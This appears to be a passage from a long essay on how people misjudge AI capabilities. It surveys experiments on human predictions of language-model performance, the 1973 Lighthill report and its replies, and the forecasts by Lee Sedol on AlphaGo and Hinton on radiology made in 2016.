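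Now suppose that she sees the model miscount the eggs first. The probability that it is strong falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, and her estimate of the probability that it can solve the mathematics problem drops from about 33% to 8%. She may well stop testing there and never learn that it can. Similarly, an early version of ChatGPT could pass the exam for a business-school course but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Anyone who saw only the counting mistake had a poor basis for predicting the exam result. A legislator who tries a chatbot once and draws conclusions about the whole technology could likewise overestimate or underestimate it.

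### How far people rely on human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people reason like this. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its successes were not correlated with human difficulty. Assuming that it would do better on the questions people found easy, or on the ones they found hard, would therefore not have helped predict its results.

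They then paid 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do, and another 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. Both groups expected less success on questions that were harder for people. The relationship was about half as steep for ChatGPT as for a person (a slope of −0.32 against −0.65), so participants relied less on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's performance, but they should have ignored it altogether. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it got a hard question right than when it got an easy one right.

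In a further experiment, participants chose sixty times whether to give a question to a person or to the AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right, so they could learn from experience. People answered 78% of the easy questions correctly and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI answered 66% of both correctly. The best policy was therefore to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. With ten questions of each type, this gives an expected 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from the AI alone and 10.1 from people alone.

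Dreyfuss and Raux's theory makes too strong a prediction about people who judge what an AI can do by what humans find difficult. It implies that these people will never settle on splitting the work, because once they see the AI win on the hard questions, they expect it to win on the easy ones too. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it all the work, but 55% split the work correctly. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" with no human features, only 15% gave it everything and 73% split the work correctly. The error is common, but experience and presentation both affect it.

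They also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions from parents. Participants saw real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, but some as stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is useless but understandable, while advice on baby food is bizarre. Among people who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% among those shown the more understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but a parent who has seen only a few mistakes can't know that, so some of this caution may have been reasonable.

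### Expecting one general ability

People could avoid many of these mistakes if they kept a separate estimate for each kind of task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 203 online workers to answer sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems whose accuracy in each subject was close to the human partners'.

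On average, participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of twelve, and another person to beat them by 0.8. The two-thirds of participants who saw their partner's true score after every set learned that the AI was better at some subjects than others, but they still expected its abilities to rise and fall together much more than another person's. When a weak AI's early scores were lower than they expected, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where on average they had already been underestimating it. Even after sixteen sets, their estimates for each subject had not fully adjusted to the scores they had seen.

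Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It complicates the idea that people simply treat AI as human, since the participants readily believed that a person might know about art and be hopeless at mathematics. They seem to have imagined the AI as a more capable person with more uniform abilities. The bias would make people more tempted to infer from the proof to the eggs with a machine than with a colleague.

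### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such inferences over a much wider range of questions. They define the human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), as the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered another question, *x′*. They asked participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

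For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict whether a person would revise their estimate, using the text of both questions and whether the first answer was right. Given one new pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT distinguished them correctly about 81% of the time. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 64% of the time after seeing ten examples. People's generalisations are therefore regular enough to predict. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%).

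A more capable model can do worse in practice if people wrongly guess what it can do. One model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tests the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. A user who tests the second concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of all three, so it is wrong a third of the time. Real models made similar mistakes. Llama-2 tracked the positions of footballers correctly in one puzzle but failed on another that was almost identical.

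To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. If *b* is the probability people would give to the model being right, the score is *b* when it is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. They then averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, where higher is better. A larger *α* gives mistakes more weight, as a more cautious user would. With *α* = 1, for someone who uses a model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. With *α* = 99, for someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

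They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly, but the evidence for this is thin. At the highest stakes, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013, and this gap was calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using beliefs that BERT predicted. The rescaling also removes most of the credit a model would get for making fewer mistakes, so at high stakes the score mainly measures how much people would doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. GPT-4's low score means that its mistakes were slightly more surprising, but it could still have caused less harm in total because it made fewer of them.

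The models are also old, since GPT-4 and Llama-2 both date from 2023, and there seems to be no direct replication with current ones. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think the problem could persist with newer models. In its mathematical model, a worker divides limited effort among projects and puts less into each one as the AI improves. If she overrates the AI, she cuts her effort too far, and over some range a larger system makes the joint results worse. If she underrates it, the results still improve as the system grows, but more slowly. Qi and Wang did not test the model on real workers.

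### Anthropomorphic projection

People must also predict what an AI system will choose when there is no single correct answer, for instance if they let it invest their money. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, use the term anthropomorphic projection for the tendency to overestimate how closely an AI's choices match people's. In January 2025 they asked 300 Americans to make choices in nine economic problems and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. They paid a bonus for accurate predictions.

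Their measure compares the average prediction *P* with the AI's average choice *Y* and people's average choice *X*:

*r* = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|).

It is 0 if the predictions match people's choices and 1 if they match the AI's. Across the nine problems it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so people's predictions were always much closer to what people chose. Three of the problems show what this means:

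| Problem | People's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| Tokens wagered on a risky bet, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |

In the betting problem, people expected GPT-4o to wager more than they did, but it wagered far less. The measure *r* is still above zero because it records only distances, not direction, so people did even worse on this problem than its value of 0.15 suggests.

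He and colleagues also found that people projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. Those who gave away more tokens expected it to give away more. In a later experiment with 300 different participants, people projected their tastes onto other people to a similar extent, but their average predictions were much more accurate, presumably because other people resemble them. Future models may choose more like people do, which would shrink the average error. But people with different tastes would still make different predictions about the same model, so some of them would be wrong.

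### Misjudging easy tasks

People misjudge what they will gain from using AI even when a task is trivial for both people and machines. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants and tasks that took under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. In the first study, people asked in advance said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks. A separate group who did the tasks with GPT-4o available used it for 47%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

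In the second study, people predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task. It saved them 7.5 seconds on average, which was not clearly different from zero, and made them about ten seconds slower on the easier tasks. They estimated quite accurately how long they would take alone, but working with AI took about twice as long as they expected. They spent more than half of their time with AI writing the request. Experienced programmers have also overestimated how much time AI saves them.

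These results concern time, and asking a chatbot to add two numbers may take longer than doing the sum yourself, even if it answers correctly. They may not apply to longer tasks, or to AI that works inside other software without a chat window. Yu and colleagues also compared different groups of people, so the studies can't show that any particular person misjudged their own behaviour.

### Whether practice or technical training helps

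The third of these studies suggests that a little practice with AI can make people worse at judging when to use it. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The group that had used AI was also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were quicker to do without it. However, two tasks are very little practice, and the effect may just be a short-lived habit.

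More experience does not clearly help either. In He and colleagues' study, people who used AI more often predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than others did, and projected their own tastes onto it about as much. But the average participant used AI only two days a week, and ordinary use seldom shows people what a model would have chosen on questions they never asked it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition require better feedback than that. The trivia players received such feedback, and they improved quickly over the first four to six sets of questions, then slowly.

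Professional skill in a task is not enough to judge whether a language model can do it. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. The consultants were experts in business, however, and had no special knowledge of AI.

None of these experiments compared AI specialists with laypeople, so we don't know whether technical training in AI would have protected the participants. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for tests with experts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who use language models to imitate people in experiments may also expect a model's successes to generalise as a person's would, but it argues for this without measuring it.

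Technical knowledge should help people avoid some mistakes. A specialist knows that language models receive text in chunks, often several letters long, so she would not be surprised by a spelling failure or take it as a sign of general stupidity. But she cannot tell from this whether a particular model can count the eggs in a photograph, and what she learned from last year's model may be wrong for this year's. She would do better to give the current model fifty photographs of egg trays and count its mistakes. An egg packer with no technical training could run this test just as well.

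## The Lighthill report of 1973: an eminent outsider judges AI research

In 1972 Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked Sir James Lighthill to assess research on artificial intelligence (AI). Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge and a leading expert on fluid dynamics. He claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. The Council published his report early in 1973 with replies from four other scientists. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole volume online.

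The Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh, one of the two main British groups, were also pressing for a DEC-10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers there used. The Council already had reports from its specialist committees, but Flowers wanted an independent view from someone outside AI with experience of interdisciplinary research. Lighthill saw a further advantage in open disagreement. He wrote that scientists who depend on military money often defend one another in public to protect their total funding, and he thought a poorer country such as Britain could not afford that.

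Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers. He called his report a lay person's "highly personal view" of AI, meant to help other lay people, such as Council members, before they studied the specialist reports.

### Three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. In category A, advanced automation, researchers tried to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, translating languages or working out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. In category C, they used computers to study the central nervous system, for example by modelling part of the brain and comparing the model with experiments. He thought both had clear aims and some respectable results, though far fewer than researchers had hoped.

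The letter B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing useful work, so a chess program counted as one. So did a program by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which could hold a typed conversation about moving blocks on an imaginary table top. Lighthill thought such work was justified mainly by what it could contribute to automation on one side and brain science on the other.

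He argued that A and C had more in common with their neighbours, control engineering and biology, than with each other, so they formed a single field only if B connected them. But the general-purpose programs in B had disappointed nearly everyone. Programs of any kind did well only when their authors built in detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. He concluded that B had failed to connect A and C, and he expected the field to split over the next twenty-five years as they moved closer to their neighbours.

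Lighthill also suggested, tentatively, that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the scientific value of the work.

### The combinatorial explosion

As a mathematician, Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets bigger, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that no computer can try them all. If a robot that stacks blocks can choose among ten moves at each step, it has 100 possible two-step plans and 1,000 three-step plans. With *n* choices at each of *r* steps, there are *n*ʳ possible plans. The table assumes a computer that checks a million plans a second, which would have been very fast in 1972.

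| Steps | Plans with 10 choices per step | Time needed | Plans with 3 choices per step | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 729 | under 0.001 seconds |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days | 531,441 | half a second |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years | 14 million | 14 seconds |

Lighthill did not expect faster computers to make blind search a workable way to prove mathematical theorems, because the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. With ten choices per step, for example, a computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

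The columns for three choices show the usual remedy, a rule of thumb, or heuristic, that makes the program ignore seven of the ten moves. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote one of the replies, gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first. The rule usually works, but a heuristic can also discard the best plan. Lighthill agreed that heuristics were effective, but he thought they were a setback for the more ambitious claims about AI because people supplied the knowledge in them. In a chess program, he wrote, "the intelligence contribution is human", and the computer adds speed and reliability.

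### The specialists reply

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* described that purpose as studying how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player has neurons or transistors, so researchers could use it as a convenient test of general ideas, as biologists use fruit flies. If McCarthy was right, work in category B did not need A or C to justify it.

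He also corrected several details. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They normally used "heuristic" to mean any device for reducing it, although some had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics. Lighthill believed that the human skill in a chess program lay in its formula for evaluating positions, but experiments had shown that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered even more.

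Lighthill had compared AI unfavourably with ordinary engineering, which had produced an automatic landing system for large aircraft with a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy pointed out that this system relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway. A plane that had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy also conceded that too many researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked. He acknowledged that some inventors of general schemes had published predictions that proved wrong, and he judged the field "only moderately successful" so far.

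Donald Michie, founder of Britain's longest-established AI group, at Edinburgh, complained about how Lighthill had gathered his evidence. The report lists McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading Americans among its sources, but according to Michie, Lighthill had read their work without asking for their opinions. The American research effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie also asked whether Lighthill should have asked to see the experimental robots when he visited Edinburgh.

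Michie compared robots with wind tunnels, which engineers use to test aerodynamics. Aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, and nobody would describe the building of wind tunnels that way. He called AI's equivalent of aerodynamics "intelligence theory" and admitted that it was still primitive. The comparison answers Lighthill's claim that category B lacked a purpose, but it does not show that the research was succeeding.

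Michie offered a list of general methods, and one of them, alpha-beta pruning, weakens Lighthill's view of heuristics. A chess program that uses this method stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. The method gives the same result as searching every line to the same depth, and it contains no human knowledge of chess strategy. At best it lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation, which delays the explosion in the number of positions but doesn't prevent it.

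Technical knowledge did not decide which side the other respondents took. Needham basically agreed with Lighthill, and thought AI researchers had taken credit for ideas that came from machine translation and elsewhere. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology but valued AI as a way to make theories of human thought precise enough to test. Sutherland wanted B to stand for "basic" research, which he thought was progressing quickly in the United States. But he saw little first-class work in Britain, where much of the research was about seven years behind.

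### The debate and the money

In June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The programme description, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, calls him very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. He had been more careful in the report, where he refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. McCarthy's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) shows that he planned to repeat his main objection, that Lighthill had not recognised the study of intellectual mechanisms "even as a proposition to be refuted". McCarthy later told the producer he thought the editing was fair.

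According to Chilton Computing, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among Britain's academic establishment, including the Council, and this lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but no one tried to start another major programme until September 1982, after a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The meeting's findings fed into the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for computing research.

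This account includes no budgets, so it can't show how much money AI lost. Confidence had also begun to fall before Lighthill wrote. In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that large sums spent on machine translation had produced very little of use. In August 1972, before the Council published anything, Sutherland, who defended AI, called British work weak. The DEC-10 was a new request, so the Council could refuse it without cutting existing grants. Edinburgh eventually got one, and by 1977 researchers there had written a well-known version of the programming language Prolog for it.

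Lighthill made no costed recommendations. The Council also had contrary advice from a panel of computing specialists, who favoured special encouragement for the field. The report probably gave officials a respectable reason not to expand a subject whose reputation was already falling. It explains the American cuts of the 1970s less convincingly, because military agencies paid for much of the American work, and in 1969 Congress had told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose.

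### What he got right and wrong

Lighthill's description of existing systems was mostly accurate. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, as he said. McCarthy had bet £250 that a program would do much better by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program of the day. Winograd's methods worked for a table of blocks but, as Lighthill had warned, never extended to ordinary conversation. Lighthill also rightly doubted the "able and respected scientists" who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

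Lighthill's own forecasts for the next twenty-five years were less reliable. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but in the 1990s banks began using programs that read handwritten amounts on cheques. He thought computers could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. By 1997 shops sold software that took dictation at normal speaking speed.

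These programs learned from examples. Lighthill had expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent this on any large scale, but a program can learn without trying every combination. In one common method, it makes a guess, measures the error and slightly adjusts thousands of internal numbers to reduce it. After many adjustments it may perform well, even though it has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible settings. Lighthill was right that the explosion defeats exhaustive search, but he wrongly treated it as an obstacle to any system that organises a large body of knowledge for itself.

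Lighthill was closer to the truth about chess than McCarthy, even though the question was central to McCarthy's own field. McCarthy wrongly expected that master-level play would require programs to recognise patterns corresponding to "chess ideas", as well as better search. In 1983 the chess machine Belle reached master level mainly by searching very fast with special hardware. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that people had tuned. This closely matches Lighthill's description of human judgement combined with a computer's speed.

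Today's language models are harder to reconcile with Lighthill's report. A single model can translate, write programs and answer questions on many subjects, although nobody wrote separate rules for each. Such models appeared after 2000, too late to refute the forecasts he gave dates for. They do count against his advice, because basic research can take much longer than twenty-five years to produce useful results. But they hardly vindicate the category B research of 1973, because they are neural networks (systems of simple connected units loosely inspired by the brain), which Lighthill put in category C. He saw some value in speculative theories about neural networks, provided that the theorists mastered the biological facts. Engineers later made these networks powerful while mostly ignoring that condition. McCarthy thought it implausible that groups of nerve cells could learn much without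 some additional organisation.

An AI specialist would have avoided several of Lighthill's other mistakes. He misunderstood the usual meaning of "heuristic", and he treated Winograd's program as a rare exception although, as Sutherland pointed out, it drew on ten years of earlier work in category B. A psychologist would have caught his error in crediting computer modelling with the idea of a brief visual memory store. Sutherland replied that psychologists had borrowed the idea from computer science and confirmed it by experiments that involved no programming.

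These are mistakes about what the field contained and where its ideas came from. Specialists were no better than Lighthill at predicting what it would achieve, and those who wrote to him about the 1980s were further off than he was. These correspondents may not have been typical, since people with bold predictions are probably more likely to send them. Still, the pattern resembles Tetlock's finding that specialists in politics forecast no better on their own subject than other experts did.

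### Was Lighthill trespassing?

Ballantyne would count Lighthill as a trespasser if he lacked enough of AI's evidence or skills to judge the field. Realising this would have given Lighthill information about how he had formed his opinion without showing that it was false. He would still have needed a good defence to stay as confident as before.

Whether AI research was worth Britain's money was a hybridized question, because the answer depended on programming, psychology, electronics and economics. An expert facing such a question knows that the tests from one field are not enough. Ballantyne contrasts this with a mechanic who has two reliable tests for an engine fault, one quick and one slow, and can skip the slow one because either is enough alone.

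Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, and each resembles something in Lighthill's report. The first is that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills. An astronomer can reasonably say this of astrology. Lighthill came close to saying it of category B, whose purpose he found hard to see. Ballantyne warns that outsiders dismiss other people's research too easily, and Lighthill's dismissal depended on leaving out the aim that McCarthy and Michie thought most important.

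A trespasser may instead claim that evidence from his or her own field settles the question. Lighthill could have said this about the combinatorial explosion, because the growth of *n*ʳ is a mathematical fact. But mathematics alone could not settle whether an intelligent program has to search all those combinations. Ballantyne suggests that people who think they have conclusive evidence should ask why the specialists are still arguing. AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and were working on ways around it.

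The third defence is that the trespasser's skills transfer, and experiments show that they sometimes do. In a 1941 study that repeated one from 1908, boys fired at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adapted faster when the researchers changed the target's depth, because the same principle still applied. But people can also apply a skill to a problem it does not suit. When a group of schoolchildren were asked the age of a captain whose ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three-quarters gave a number. Lighthill's argument about learning looks like a sophisticated version of this mistake, since he recognised a familiar mathematical form and applied it to a problem it only partly fitted. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, add that skills transfer well only if people are familiar with the new subject, which is hard to achieve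 in two months.

Ballantyne also thinks outsiders can earn what he calls an easement, a right of way across another field, by asking its experts to test their answers. Lighthill partly did this. He named about fifty people whose writings or comments he had used, but he would have benefited from showing his draft to McCarthy, who would surely have told him that it left out the field's main aim.

### Authority, neighbours and squatters

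Lighthill told his readers plainly that he was a lay person in AI, but such a disclaimer may not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, a philosophical paper about courtrooms, argues that expert witnesses still trespass if they merely add that they are not speaking as experts. Lighthill was not testifying in court, but the Council had chosen him partly for his scientific standing, and its members would have found that hard to forget as they read his report.

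DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices, who usually cannot check what experts tell them. This explanation also covers experts who trespass without noticing. By this standard Lighthill behaved fairly well. He answered an invitation, admitted his limits and urged the Council to compare different informed views before deciding. Television viewers had less information than the Council, but they at least heard three opponents answer him. On DiPaolo's account, Lighthill's conduct is a separate question from his accuracy, because an adviser can respect an audience and still mislead it by mistake.

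The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson thinks experts may cross boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows, because fields overlap. For example, an oncologist might recommend a bone-marrow transplant, but a haematologist in charge of the same patient might reject it because the patient cannot absorb enough food to recover. The haematologist is not an expert on cancer but knows enough about medicine, and about this patient, to make the decision. Watson thinks experts' authority on a neighbouring problem depends on how much of it their competence covers. Complete outsiders can be useful too. When the drug company Eli Lilly posted online 21 problems that its chemists could not solve, outsiders solved more than a third of them.

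Lighthill's experience overlapped with AI in places. He chaired the steering committee of a unit that made maps by computer, where he saw that geographical data needs specialised methods of storage. This supported his claim that programs need detailed knowledge of their subject, which was a fair description of the programs of 1973. However, Watson's test would not have caught his most serious error, which was to draw the wrong conclusion from the combinatorial explosion. He and the AI researchers shared the mathematics behind it.

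The economics writer Noah Smith raises a different objection, about who draws the boundaries of a field. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion, he points out that experts in a field largely certify one another, so a group can occupy a subject without understanding it. He calls this epistemic squatting and accuses string theorists and one school of macroeconomists of it. He also thinks Ballantyne neglects the benefits of outsiders, who bring competition and feel less pressure to agree. Smith cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested how to make people more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group produced more novel ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. But novel ideas are not necessarily good, and the study did not test whether outsiders can judge which research will succeed.

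Smith's worry fits the AI researchers of 1973 quite well. Michie thought that researchers should choose their own problems, and in the same reply he asked for an American computer. McCarthy's complaint about unexplained programs suggests that researchers in the field were not checking their own work very strictly. The Council had good reason to ask someone with no stake in the answer what its funding had achieved.

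Probably no one was an expert on every part of the question of AI's prospects. Sutherland and Needham, who took opposite sides, both wrote that they were not experts in AI. McCarthy was, but forecasting AI over twenty-five years also required knowledge of the brain, the future price of computing and what businesses would buy. By Ballantyne's definition, anyone who confidently answered the whole question was trespassing, including the heads of AI laboratories. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople who adjudicate between experts do something close to trespassing themselves. If so, Council members who tried to decide between Lighthill and Michie did the same.

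Some parts of the question did fall within someone's expertise. McCarthy could explain why chess programs lost, a mathematician could calculate how fast a search grows, and an electronics engineer could estimate what a computer would cost in five years. The Council would have done better to put each of these questions to the person who could answer it, and to treat anyone's forecast for 1997 as a guess.

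## Two predictions of 2016: Lee Sedol on Go and Geoffrey Hinton on radiology

In February 2016 Lee Sedol, the strongest Go player of the previous decade, predicted that he would beat the computer program AlphaGo. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Both predictions failed, and people still quote them. Lighthill had been an outsider to AI, whereas Lee's knowledge of Go and Hinton's knowledge of neural networks each covered half of what they needed to know. Lee didn't understand AlphaGo, and Hinton didn't understand radiologists' work.

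### Lee's forecast and the match

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround the most territory. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, said in Scientific American that he had expected Fan to win, and that Go players had thought machines were about ten years from professional level.

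Lee Sedol based his forecast on the October games, which DeepMind published in January 2016. Youkyung Lee (2016) reported for the Associated Press, in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, that a month before the match Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He thought the program had played slightly below his level in October and had not had enough time to improve. He added that in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess.

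On 8 March, the day before the match, Lee became less sure that he would win every game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reports that someone had explained the algorithm to him, and that he now thought it might have acquired some human intuition. *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* (Yoon, 2016) quotes him as saying that he might lose a game if he made a human mistake. Learning a little about AlphaGo moved his forecast in the right direction, but only by about one game.

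AlphaGo won 4–1. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2016), records that Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth with a brilliant 78th move, and lost a close fifth. VentureBeat reported that after the third game he apologised and said he had "misjudged the capabilities of AlphaGo". He thought he would have lost the first game even if he could replay it. Michael Redmond, an American professional, noticed after the second game that AlphaGo's opening play was now as strong as the rest of its game.

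### Five months of improvement

Lee may have judged the old games correctly. Other professionals who studied them gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against him, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview with Chris Maddison of the AlphaGo team. If the games were independent, those odds would give AlphaGo less than a 1% chance of winning the match. But the games were not independent, because the main uncertainty was how strong the program had become, which affected all five.

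AlphaGo had kept training since October. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from the positions those moves led to. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says that the program learned first from the games of strong amateurs and then by playing itself tens of millions of times. A professional who played three games a day for thirty years would play fewer than 33,000 games. Because AlphaGo was playing itself, its opponent also improved as it trained.

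DeepMind later published ratings that suggest how much the program had improved. It gave 3,144 points to the version that beat Fan and 3,739 to the version that beat Lee. On this scale, a player who leads by *D* points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), so the newer version, with its lead of 595 points, should beat the older one in about 97% of games.

The professionals' estimate of 5 to 10% means that Lee was about 380 to 510 points stronger than the October version. If AlphaGo then gained 595 points, its chance of winning each game against him rose to between 62 and 77%. The professionals could therefore have been right about the October version and still badly wrong about the March one. The conversion is rough, because DeepMind calculated its ratings largely from games between programs. Larger networks and faster chips also contributed to the gain, along with self-play.

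The October games may also have made AlphaGo look weaker than it was. It played to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin, so when it was ahead it gave up points for safety. A professional could easily mistake such moves for errors. Fan was also ranked only 633rd in the world, so a 5–0 win could not show how much stronger than him the program was.

Some of the evidence about improvement was public before the match. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* listed changes that Google could make by March, such as training one network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million. It also described one type of mistake as having no quick fix. The list showed that five months mattered, but not how much stronger the program would become.

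Lee's career gave him a poor sense of how much AlphaGo could improve in five months. Ke Jie, another world champion, said after the match that players at his level find it very hard to improve even a little, while AlphaGo could play hundreds of practice games a day (The Jordan Times). Go had given Lee the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, but only about positions and human opponents. He had never watched a program like AlphaGo develop. In a July 2026 lecture, reported in Kim (2026), *알파고 대국 10년…개발자는 노벨상, 韓 현주소 아쉬워*, he recalled thinking that Go would be in danger within a few years, though not in 2016. He admitted that he had not even tried to find out about the AI.

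### What others expected

Knowing about AI did not guarantee a better forecast. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian AI researcher known for his work on games, expected Lee Sedol to win. Hajin Lee, a Go professional who was secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought Lee Sedol and AlphaGo had an equal chance. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, posted on a Go forum, Tilley (2016) predicted that Lee Sedol would win 4–1 and thought AlphaGo might take one game because it never got tired.

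DeepMind's researchers were more hopeful. Maddison said that internal tests had given them confidence, but that they did not know how strong the program was against a player of Lee's level and that no one had expected it to improve so much. Their advantage over Schaeffer probably came more from access to the current program than from a better understanding of AI. Lee could not run those tests, so part of his error came from lacking evidence that skill at Go could not have supplied.

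### Hinton's advice

Hinton said "People should stop training radiologists now" at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, as Data Skeptic notes. AuntMinnie's *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology* dates the statement to October 2016. Some later reports say November, possibly because the video appeared online then. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that "it might be ten years".

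In June 2026 Hinton recalled the occasion as a lecture at a hospital and said he had not thought of it as a public statement. But the economist Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, has posted the video. He recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that neither objected.

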